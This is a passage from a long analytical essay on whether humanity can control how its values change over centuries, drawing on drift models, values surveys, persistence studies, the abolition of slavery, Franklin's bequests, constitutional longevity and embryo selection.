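Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which might let people escape competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. The last would let a group ignore its rivals, as the Andaman Islanders could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If the future is bound to be evolutionary without any of these conditions, then, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover,

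P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these at 60, 70 and 80 per cent would have to accept at least a 34 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figures. The 34 per cent is a minimum because a world government might collapse or might not use its power to choose. People would also need to know far more than they do now about the long-run consequences of their choices. And if defenders had the advantage, each group might control its own territory without anyone controlling the direction of humanity as a whole.

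AI might help rivals coordinate. For example, they could jointly build machines that enforced a treaty, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machines. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write disarmament software that looked legitimate but would let a country claim credit for dismantling fake warheads. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as warheads.

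### More control or less

Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right that, even without AI, future humans would drift until they made a world we would find worthless, then people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over it. He doesn't want them to fix today's particular values for ever, and he wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. He is still uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

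Hanson tells Grace that control over the long-run future seems neither feasible nor fair. He says that if the people of 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, the result would probably have been bad. He warns Mowshowitz that managing how values evolve would require some form of global government, which people have little experience running and which could be very dangerous. He also fears that strict control over digital minds would stop them from forming their own cultures, and so prolong cultural drift.

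Carlsmith and Hanson are mostly arguing about what people should do, so neither needs to claim that anyone controls the long-run future now. The fact that nobody has controlled it before doesn't settle the matter, since it could be a reason to start trying or a sign that trying would fail.

### How a sceptic would judge the four futures

Future 1 would be the first long-run future that anyone had controlled, at least on the matters its charter covers. Sceptics can accept this, because their claim is about the generations so far. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future in a similar case, where some group of humans decides what goals to give AI systems that then run the world. But the founders would have less complete control if rival states had rushed to write the charter because each feared that another would write one first. Competition would then have determined part of the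 charter's content.

Future 2 is much like history so far. Each generation makes its own laws, but nobody decides how values will change, so humans have not lost control of how they change. If the whole world voted as one body, each generation would control what it voted on for as long as later generations kept its decisions.

In Future 3, the AI systems' influence over the voters does not by itself show that humanity has lost control. Earlier voters got their values from parents, preachers and markets, and no generation steered the combined effect of those influences either. The voters may have less influence over their own lives than people used to, which is one of Garfinkel's clearer worries. They may also be failing to use an opportunity that earlier generations lacked, because they have machines that carry out whatever they decide together.

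In Future 4, parents have a great deal of control over what their own children are like, but nobody controls what humanity as a whole becomes. Suppose 1 per cent of children are designed to be devout, and that devout people choose the same for their own children and have larger families. If their numbers grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would make up about four fifths of humanity after 300 years, even though nobody had chosen a devout world.

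## How far and how fast human values have changed

People who hold the four views disagree partly because they expect values to drift in different ways. If values can change only within a narrow range, preservationists have less to fear from a world like Future 2, where each generation governs itself. If reasons have little influence on how values change, few real changes will meet the conditions of the endorsed-change view. Surveys and historical records provide evidence on both questions, but a simple model helps show how much that evidence could settle.

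### How closely children must resemble their parents

Suppose researchers score 100 societies from 0 to 100 on how much their people want children to obey, and score the same societies again every generation. A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores means that the old scores predict the new ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they don't help at all. If each generation's scores correlate at r with its parents' scores, and nothing pulls people back towards the values of more distant ancestors, the correlation after n generations is

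rⁿ

Three hundred years is about twelve generations. If r, the correlation between parents' and children's scores, is 0.9, the correlation after twelve generations is 0.28. If r is 0.98, it is 0.78. Squaring these figures shows that the ancestors' scores would predict 8 per cent of the variation in the descendants' scores in the first case and 62 per cent in the second. So a difference in how closely children resemble their parents that hardly anyone would notice determines whether most of the old pattern survives.

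This correlation measures whether societies keep their positions relative to one another, not how far they have moved. If every society's score fell by 30 points, the correlation would still be perfect. A simple model of distance starts every society at 50 and moves its score up or down at random each generation, typically by 2 points. If nothing pulls the score back, its typical distance from 50 after n generations is 2√n, which keeps growing.

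Shared biology might pull it back. For example, it might be very hard to raise a generation of parents who don't care whether their children listen to them at all. Suppose that in each generation this pull closes a tenth of the gap between the society's score and 50, before the next random move. The typical distance is then

2 × √((1 − 0.81ⁿ) / 0.19)

which levels off at about 4.6 points.

| Years | Generations | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with the pull |
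|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 12 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 20.0 | 4.6 |

After 50 years the two cases differ by about a tenth of a point, which no survey could detect, and good international surveys go back only about 40 years. A weaker pull would be even harder to detect. If biology closed only a hundredth of the gap each generation, the typical distance after 300 years would be 6.6 points instead of 6.9, so even with perfect data for that whole period, researchers could barely distinguish it from no pull.

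Bounded drift also doesn't preserve anyone's particular values, because societies change places within the range. Once they have spread out as far as the stronger pull allows, their scores correlate at 0.9 from one generation to the next, and therefore at only 0.28 after twelve generations.

### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used its seven rounds to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They analysed answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. For each question, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely those averages were spread in each round.

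Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The share of people who chose obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan between each country's first and latest surveys.

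Values changed by different amounts in countries with similar economic growth. Income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On the 0-to-1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more similar in their values. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth may have encouraged tolerance in the West while prompting other regions to affirm their own traditions, but they don't claim to have shown what caused either change.

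The divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data for three consecutive decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. This slowdown could happen even if drift has no limit, because a distance that grows with the square root of time doubles only when the elapsed time quadruples. Survey scales also have endpoints, so if everyone in a country already says that divorce is always justifiable, the country's score can't move any further, even if their values keep changing.

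Some of these changes may not be value drift. Someone may accept divorce only because she no longer believes it harms children, and the survey doesn't record people's reasons.

### Changed minds and changed populations

A country's average opinion can shift because people change their minds or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. In 1972, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) asked which process usually explains such shifts.

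They used groups of people the survey had interviewed three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Their method compares each person's third answer with the first two. If someone changes their mind for good between the first and second interviews, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first. If the second answer was a slip or a passing mood, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

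One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary, about 129 people should have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

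Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions and scales in this way. About 40 per cent of these showed no sign of lasting change, and no more than 5 per cent of people changed lastingly on any question or scale. The strongest evidence of change concerned confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. The obvious explanation is that Americans had elected a new president, so people were answering the same question about a different administration.

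Views on gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, and many people changed their minds about same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also grew over this period, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Kiley and Vaisey think that adults were unusually open to revising their views on gay rights because the issue was so prominent. They connect this to the theory that public opinion can move quickly when political leaders and other prominent people change their position. If that is right, people may have changed their views as much because they followed these leaders as because the arguments persuaded them.

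*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a different statistical method and found even less lasting change. Vaisey and Kiley ran 536 tests, each on one question in one group of respondents. Fixed dispositions explained the answers better in 71 per cent of the tests, lasting change explained them better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The three items that showed lasting change in every group were reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

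These results are easy to overstate because each group was followed for only about four years. Even if only a random 1 per cent of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, about 22 per cent would do so at least once in 50 years. The 2020 method would also miss a shift that moved everyone equally in the same direction. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence, from much longer panels, that people's values change after major life transitions.

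Still, many attitudes seem to be settled by the age of 18, especially on gender, race and the family. This somewhat supports Hanson's claim that arguments rarely change people's values, at least for adults. The evidence is much weaker for teenagers, who may weigh arguments carefully or may absorb what the people around them think. So for both the living-generation and the endorsed-change views, a lot depends on what happens to people before they are old enough to vote or take part in surveys like these.

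### Differences that lasted for centuries

Some economists claim to have found attitudes that survived for hundreds of years. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and many towns, though not all, murdered their Jewish residents. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth compared 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the early twentieth century. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns that had carried out pogroms in 1348–50. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high in those towns, and their residents sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

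Six hundred years is about 24 generations. If the towns' attitudes had correlated at 0.9 from one generation to the next, the correlation over the whole period would be only 0.08. At 0.98 it would be 0.62. So if the link is real, either parents passed on their attitudes very faithfully or something else kept renewing them. Parents could have done so because most of the towns were small and few outsiders moved in. Public events could also have renewed the attitudes, since the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its attack of 1337 every year until 1968. The link was weaker in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly after 1750.

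The sixfold figure is based on few events. Voigtländer and Voth count 20 pogroms in the 1920s, 19 of them in places with a record of medieval violence, so one or two more attacks in places without such a record would have changed the ratio a good deal. The votes and letters therefore matter as further evidence. The comparison is also between towns, and differences between towns can persist while attitudes across the whole country become much more or less hostile.

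Another well-known study traces differences in gender roles to the way people farmed. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn argue in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* that men therefore did most of the farm work in societies that used the plough, and that people there came to believe women belonged at home. They find that the descendants of those societies still have less equal gender roles, even where few people farm. The effect is modest. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024), they attribute 6 per cent of the variation in women's labour force participation to a tradition of plough farming.

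The same pattern appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who live under different laws from those of their parents' home countries. This suggests that families carry the beliefs with them. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, retested the result and found that it held up with other measures of inequality. Plough use predicted women's participation in the labour force but not men's, as expected if the explanation is right. He also found that the plough had less influence on people whose ancestors lived through unstable climates between 500 and 1900. One explanation is that people have less reason to copy earlier generations when conditions have changed.

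The main criticism of such studies is that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, so 250 towns may provide far less independent information than 250 unrelated towns would. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019) examined 27 studies and found that a made-up variable with a similar geographical pattern often fitted the modern data better than the real historical one did.

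In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each town two unrelated numbers, both of which varied smoothly from place to place. A standard test should wrongly find a relationship between the two only about 5 per cent of the time. With no correction for geography, it did so in about 38 per cent of their simulations.

They then retested 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarities between neighbouring places. Only two remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two more were significant at 10 per cent, including the study of German pogroms. Its p-value was 0.07, meaning that a result at least as strong would turn up about 7 per cent of the time if there were no real link. For the study of the plough, the figure was 18 per cent.

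Conley and Kelly stress that they haven't disproved any of these studies, because the data may be too weak to reveal a real effect. Their test is demanding, since it usually divides the map into only four large regions. Vu corrected for geography differently and found that the plough result held. *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, records a 2024 reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi that found an even larger effect. But a result that depends this much on the choice of correction is weak support for a claim about what families can pass down over centuries. The German evidence is somewhat stronger, and it includes a plausible explanation of how hatred survived in some towns and faded in others.

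*Persistence a critical review* (2023) separates three questions: whether an old difference has lasted, whether it caused the modern one, and whether culture passed it on. Even if all three answers are yes for the German towns and the plough, these are cases of persistence without control, because the people who burned their neighbours in 1349 were not trying to influence an election in 1928, and farmers did not adopt the plough to keep women out of offices.

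### Why slavery ended

Whether reasons drive values is easier to examine in one large change, such as the abolition of slavery. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire, and gave £20 million in compensation to the owners but nothing to the people they had enslaved. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil did so in 1888. Historians still disagree about why abolition happened when it did.

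Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer served British capitalism. In his account, profits from slavery had helped to pay for industrialisation, but by the time of abolition the Caribbean colonies were in decline and manufacturers wanted cheap sugar from anywhere. If he is right, British policy followed profit, which for a time happened to favour the just outcome, and slavery would have continued had Caribbean sugar stayed profitable enough. Abolition would then give little support to the endorsed-change view, because an earlier opponent of slavery might have been delighted by the result but would have had no reason to trust the process that produced it.

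Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the British slave trade was thriving when Parliament banned it, so Britain acted against its own economic interest. Slavery in the American South was still very profitable just before the Civil War. Economic interest may have affected how hard slave owners resisted and how much abolition cost, but it doesn't easily explain why anyone wanted to abolish a profitable institution.

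A second explanation for abolition is moral argument. From the 1780s, Quakers and other campaigners in Britain published evidence about the slave ships, organised mass petitions and persuaded many families to give up sugar. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, wrote a widely read autobiography. If people changed their minds because they learned what slavery was like and could not justify it, abolition is close to an ideal case for the endorsed-change view.

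The timing is a problem for this account, though. Aristotle reported that some people thought slavery was contrary to nature and therefore unjust. If the basic objection was available more than two thousand years before it prevailed, something besides its quality must explain why it finally did.

Historians who stress politics and chance think abolition might easily have come much later, or not at all. Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution mattered a great deal, because it made the British anxious about their moral standing and gave opposition to slavery a new political use. Enslaved people also put pressure on governments by revolting. They rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 came shortly before Parliament voted to abolish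 slavery.

On the endorsed-change view, the verdict on abolition would then be mixed. The reasons against slavery may have been as good as the campaigners thought, and many earlier people could accept petitions and testimony as methods. But if success depended on a lost war and a well-timed revolt, nobody before 1780 could have relied on those reasons to prevail, and earlier people were lucky rather than in control. Defenders of the view could take this as a reason to build institutions that make good arguments more likely to win.

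These accounts are compatible, and a combination of them fits the timing and the costs better than any one alone. Arguments gave the campaigners their aim, organisation and revolt gave them power, and economic conditions made the aim easier to achieve in some places than in others. Nobody can test how much the arguments contributed by rerunning the eighteenth century without them.

Enslaved people already opposed their own enslavement, so not everyone had to be persuaded, though all three accounts can also make it seem that way. For enslaved people, abolition was mostly a change in who had power, and owners often lost that power before they changed their minds. So under the endorsed-change view, it matters whose endorsement counts. An owner in 1780 might have accepted change through debate but never through revolt, while the people he enslaved had no vote in Parliament and might have judged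 the two methods very differently.

### Looking 300 years ahead

None of this evidence yields a single rate of drift that we could project forward. Australians changed their minds about childhood obedience within a few decades, while hostility to Jews may have lasted in some German towns for six centuries. Values probably drift at different rates, and a value can hold steady for generations and then shift quickly once it becomes a public issue, so an estimate of r for one value in one period is little help in estimating it for another value or period.

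The conditions behind past rates of value change may not last. If Garfinkel is right that technology has mattered more than drift over the long run, the historical record mostly shows the effects of inventions people already have, such as ploughs and factories. If Hanson is right that competition between cultures has weakened, values could now change in ways we would not predict from older records.

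The historical record puts a minimum on how far human values can move. Human biology has changed very little since Aristotle defended slavery, so any limits it sets on values are wide enough to include both his Athens and countries that treat slavery as a crime. Even if such limits exist, people 300 years from now could stay well within them and still want things that would appal us.

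## What past attempts to bind later generations achieved

If values can change that much, a generation that wants to govern the distant future will have to govern people who disagree with it. Earlier generations tried to do this with wills, trusts and constitutions. A few of these lasted two hundred years, long enough to compare their results with what their founders intended.

### Franklin's bequests

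Two friends lent Benjamin Franklin the money to set up his printing business, and he wanted to help other young craftsmen in the same way. In June 1789, ten months before he died, he added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where he had made his fortune.

Franklin, in *The Last Will and Testament of Benjamin Franklin*, asked each city to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship there. Each borrower needed two respectable citizens to guarantee his loan, which could be between £15 and £60. He had to repay a tenth of it every year with the interest, so that the managers could lend the money again. If every pound stayed on loan for a century, the fund would grow to

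£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £131,500

which Franklin put at £131,000. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. Multiplying by 131 again gives £4,061,000, of which £1,061,000 would go to the city's inhabitants and £3 million to the state government. The plan left little room for idle money or bad debts. At 4 per cent, the first century would have produced only about £50,500.

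When Franklin's 200-year trusts ended in 1990, Boston's held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, according to Billy Penn (2023). Franklin had projected about $16 million for each city, at the rate in his day of roughly four dollars to the pound. Boston reached a little over a quarter of that and Philadelphia an eighth, even before allowing for inflation. Boston's fund was about three times the size of Philadelphia's by 1890, and BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) quotes a Boston banker who credited "keeping the politicians out". The two funds had the same founder, starting sum and terms, so Franklin's intentions can't explain the difference.

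The loan scheme was open only to young men who had served apprenticeships, and fewer did so as factories replaced workshops in the nineteenth century. The £60 limit on each loan made matters worse as the fund grew, because keeping £131,000 on loan would have taken over 2,000 borrowers at once. Franklin foresaw that Boston might run short of borrowers and let the managers lend the surplus to other towns in Massachusetts, but apprenticeship was declining there too.

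After the first century, Boston used its money to found a trade school, the Franklin Union, as Mental Floss recounts. Philadelphia's share helped create a science museum, the Franklin Institute. Franklin had suggested piping water into Philadelphia from Wissahickon Creek, but he left the choice of public works to the managers. The rules on lending also loosened, and from 1960 more than 7,000 medical students took out loans.

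Franklin was clearly in control while the managers lent to young craftsmen on his terms, since they would have lent to other people if he had named them instead. By the 1890s, his wishes still determined when the managers could spend the money and roughly how much of it, but the managers chose to spend it on the school and the museum. The medical loans kept his general aim of helping young people start work but dropped most of his description of whom to help. Nobody needed his approval, though he might well have given it.

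In 1958, Massachusetts passed a law to end its Benjamin Franklin trust early and hand over all the money. Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died* reports that the state's Supreme Court intervened, and the trust continued until 1990. Franklin's timetable survived an elected legislature's attempt to shorten it 168 years after his death because living judges and trustees still thought his terms should count.

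Franklin left the use of the final payment to the living, writing that he was "not presuming to carry my views farther". Pennsylvania and Philadelphia still divided the $2 million as he had asked. The city received about $520,000, or 26 per cent, which matches the £1,061,000 out of £4,061,000 that he had specified. The mayor suggested spending it on a party featuring the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. Stewart, writing for the Ann Arbor District Library, lists other ideas, including low-income housing and paying down government deficits. A lawyer appointed to represent Franklin's interests recommended helping recent high-school graduates train for a trade, and a judge agreed. This use followed Franklin's original aim, although he had not required it.

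One of Franklin's smaller gifts lasted much better. He left £100 to Boston's free schools for silver medals for pupils, and *Ben's Life and Will*, an account of his bequests, reports that the schools first awarded them in 1793 and still do. But schools have kept wanting to reward good pupils, so Franklin was helping later people do something they were happy to do, which is much easier than making them do something they reject.

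### What the law allows the dead to do

For centuries, courts have had to decide how long a dead person's wishes should bind the living. The traditional rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from the seventeenth century, voids some gifts of property that could stay unsettled for too long. When the gift is made, it must be certain that any right to the property will either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of some relevant person then alive. If that person is a newborn who lives to 90, the limit is 111 years.

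Suppose a man leaves his farm to his first descendant to become a doctor. Under the rule against perpetuities, the gift is void even if his daughter is already in medical school, because it could be 300 years before a descendant becomes a doctor. Like Jefferson's proposed 19-year limit on laws, the rule ties the power of the dead to the length of human lives. But lawmakers can relax it, and some American states now allow private trusts to last for a thousand years.

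Charitable trusts can generally last forever, so courts need a way to change purposes that become obsolete. When a charitable gift's original purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, the cy-près doctrine (from the Law French for "as near as possible") lets a court redirect the gift to a similar purpose that fits the donor's broader intention. For example, the Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. The United States abolished slavery before the courts had settled his will. In 1867, the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to educating freed people and helping poor Black residents of Boston.

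Jackson's case is fairly easy, because circumstances had changed while the judges broadly shared his aims. Stephen Girard's is harder. Girard, a Philadelphia merchant who died in 1831, left a fortune to found a school for poor white orphan boys. The school could have gone on admitting only white boys, but many people had come to think this was wrong. After years of protests and lawsuits, federal courts made the school admit Black boys in 1968, and it began to admit girls in 1984. The school still has Girard's name and still educates children from poor families, but he lost control over whom it excludes.

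### How long constitutions last

Constitutions provide many more cases. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006, of which 192 were still in force. It estimated that half of all constitutions end by the age of 18 and that only 19 per cent reach 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a typical lifespan of 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar, calculated in November 2025 that constitutions had lasted 43 years on average in Western Europe and North America, but only 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

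A new constitution can keep some of the old one's contents. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor. The correlation was 0.98 between versions of the same constitution before and after a year of amendments.

They think most constitutional replacements begin with a leader who finds the existing limits inconvenient. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina faced similar limits but had them amended, and their countries' constitutions survived.

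This helps to explain why ease of amendment was one of the strongest predictors of survival. A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review whether laws complied with them, and where democracies had ratified them through a referendum or an elected convention.

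The amendment rules may not explain the whole gap between 70 and 13 per cent. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton later found that a country's habits of amendment predict constitutional change better than its formal rules do. A country used to settling disputes by amendment might keep its constitution for a long time under many different rules.

When a constitution is hard to amend, judges can still adapt it to some extent through interpretation. Elkins and colleagues point out that the US Supreme Court has filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century text to suit modern life. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2012) argues that Latin American countries are more likely to replace their constitutions when politicians can't adapt them by amendment or judicial interpretation.

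But a constitution can outlast its founders' wishes. The Brazilian and Argentine constitutions lasted because presidents could remove the limits that the drafters had placed on presidential power. How long a document lasts is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how long anyone's intentions last.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some founders try to bind later generations by putting certain provisions beyond amendment. Norway's constitution of 1814 allows changes only if they do not contradict its principles or alter its "spirit". *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) counts 316 amendments since then. The original text barred Jews from the country until an amendment lifted the ban in 1851. At first only property holders and civil servants could vote, but by 1913 almost all adults over 25 could. Norway also went from a monarchy with constitutional limits to government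 by parliament.

Many of the men who wrote Norway's constitution in 1814 might have thought that at least one of these changes altered its spirit, but later Norwegians decided what that spirit was.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, the constitution adopted for West Germany in 1949, is known as the "eternity clause". It forbids amendments that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters had seen the Nazis use legal procedures to dismantle a democracy and wanted to make that impossible.

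The clause still leaves a lot for later people to decide. In 1957, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law that made sex between men a crime. Germany has since repealed that law and allowed same-sex couples to marry, and few German judges today would consider the old law compatible with human dignity. The constitution protected dignity throughout, but people's understanding of what it required changed. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will also expire when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

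Most Germans have so far wanted to keep democracy, so nobody knows whether the constitutional clause that protects it would hold against a lasting majority that opposed democracy. A ban on amendment can fail quickly. Elkins and colleagues mention a Bolivian constitution of 1828 that forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivia adopted a new constitution in 1831.

### Founders and interpreters

Some bindings, such as Norway's constitution and Franklin's loans, lasted because later people reinterpreted them, but reinterpretation doesn't explain every case. Boston's school medals survived with no obvious change of purpose because later people still liked the idea. Courts ended Girard's racial restriction by overriding it, not by reinterpreting it. Vague wording leaves more room for reinterpretation, yet Ginsburg and Melton find that detailed constitutions last longer. They suggest that detail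 shows that the parties could agree, and gives powerful groups a stake in keeping the document.

These cases support the narrower claim that when later people reject what a binding requires, it usually lasts only if someone can change its requirements. We should be cautious even about this, because famous bindings that survived attract more attention than the thousands of forgotten wills and charters.

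We can judge who controlled the result by imagining a change first in Franklin's wishes and then, separately, in the people who interpreted them. If Franklin had left his money to train clergymen, Philadelphia's judge would probably not have spent it on trades in 1990. If the judge had thought like the mayor, the city might have had a concert. Franklin and the judge therefore both had some control. Franklin's wishes narrowed the choices that people would take seriously, and living people chose among them.

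A founder's control can weaken even when every interpreter tries to be faithful. A court that redirects a gift might choose the purpose closest to the founder's original one, or the purpose closest to the trust's recent work. If successive courts do the latter, a series of small changes can take the trust far from what the founder intended. Lending to apprentices, running a trade school and lending to future surgeons each resemble the one before, but Franklin meant his loans for young artificers setting up shop and probably would not have counted surgeons among them.

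Defenders of the endorsed-change view might say that founders remain in control if they chose how later people could revise their plans. This fits Franklin, who gave his managers discretion in advance. It fits Norway's founders less well, because they accepted a procedure for amendments but also tried to limit what amendments could change. Preservationists would credit founders only with the features that still depend on what they wanted, such as the 26 per cent share that Philadelphia received. Sceptics can point out that every founder here relied on the cooperation of later people, who could have refused.

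### When the interpreter is a copy of the founder

AI could remove that reliance. In the institutions described earlier, which store their founders' minds and run on loyal machines, the interpreter could be a faithful copy of the founder. Philadelphia needed a lawyer to say what Franklin would have wanted, which a copy of Franklin could have said himself. If machines had then carried out his decision, no mayor or judge would have needed to agree with it.

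Such a copy might be quite flexible. In his will of July 1788, Franklin left £2,000 to make the Schuylkill River navigable. Less than a year later he cancelled the gift, partly because he had learned that the work was unlikely to start for many years, and put the money into his loan scheme instead. A copy that could learn might have dropped the loans as readily once apprenticeships became rare, but the decision would still have depended on Franklin's judgement rather than that of the people of Philadelphia.

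AI enforcement would also make past constitutions a poor guide to how long one generation could bind later ones. Rigid constitutions have tended to end early because people who could not change them could still get rid of them. If AI prevented that, a completely rigid constitution could last for centuries.

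## How enhancement could change what humans value

A founder who can't rely on later people to carry out his wishes could try to change those people, as the parents in Future 4 do with their children. As of 2026, nobody can reliably choose a child's dispositions, but companies already sell a weak form of this choice, and some medical treatments have the side effect of changing what adults want.

### What exists now

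Embryo selection is the form of enhancement now on sale. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads their DNA and gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes the company Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) concludes that clinics should not yet offer such scores even to reduce the risk of disease, and that nobody should use them to select non-medical traits.

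Selecting for IQ might also change people's values. In PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, a researcher named Edwards says that siblings with higher genetic scores for intelligence and education tend to be more liberal. He cautions that the genetic variants may affect politics in some way other than through intelligence. Either way, parents who select for intelligence could unintentionally shift the next generation's politics.

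Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing between embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. But editing is best suited to traits that depend on one or a few genes. Attitudes seem to depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, most of them unknown, so editing a child's values remains speculative.

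Drugs and implants can already change what adults want, though crudely. Some people who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively. Many of them hate the urge, so their ultimate values may be intact. Mantione, Figee and Denys treated a Dutch man's obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in his brain. They reported in 2014 that he had become devoted to the music of Johnny Cash, but went back to his old favourites whenever the stimulator ran down. Nobody had intended this, and no implant can yet give someone a value chosen in advance.

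Longer lives could affect values without altering anyone's mind, because young people would replace old ones more slowly. In a stable population where everyone dies at 80, it takes 31 years for new adults to replace half of those over 18. If everyone lived to 200, it would take 91 years. No trial has shown that any treatment slows human ageing.

### What twin studies show about attitudes

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who are genetically no closer than other siblings. If identical twins' attitudes correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the simplest method is to double the difference, which gives a heritability of 40 per cent.

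Estimates of the heritability of social and political attitudes mostly fall between 30 and 60 per cent, and data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies also point to genetic influence. For conservatism, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites estimates of 65 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women from a study of Virginian twins and their relatives, and 56 per cent from a Minnesota study of twins raised apart. There is less evidence on moral attitudes, but Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* that political personality shares genetic influences with altruism and trust in others.

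These figures do not mean that genes fix anyone's opinions. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes one study in which genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after about the age of 20. *Great minds think different* suggests that genes might matter more after people leave home because adults can seek out friends, jobs and ideas that suit their temperament, and these then shape their politics. So genes may influence opinions through the surrounding culture, and people with the same temperament could form different opinions in a different culture.

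Heritability also concerns differences within a population, and is little guide to how far the whole population can change. American support for a law against interracial marriage fell sharply within three decades, too fast for genetic change to explain. High heritability also does not mean that anyone can find the genes responsible. A search through the DNA of several thousand Australians and Swedes found no single variant with a statistically reliable link to political ideology. The heritability estimates may also be too high if families and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

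### Twelve generations of embryo selection

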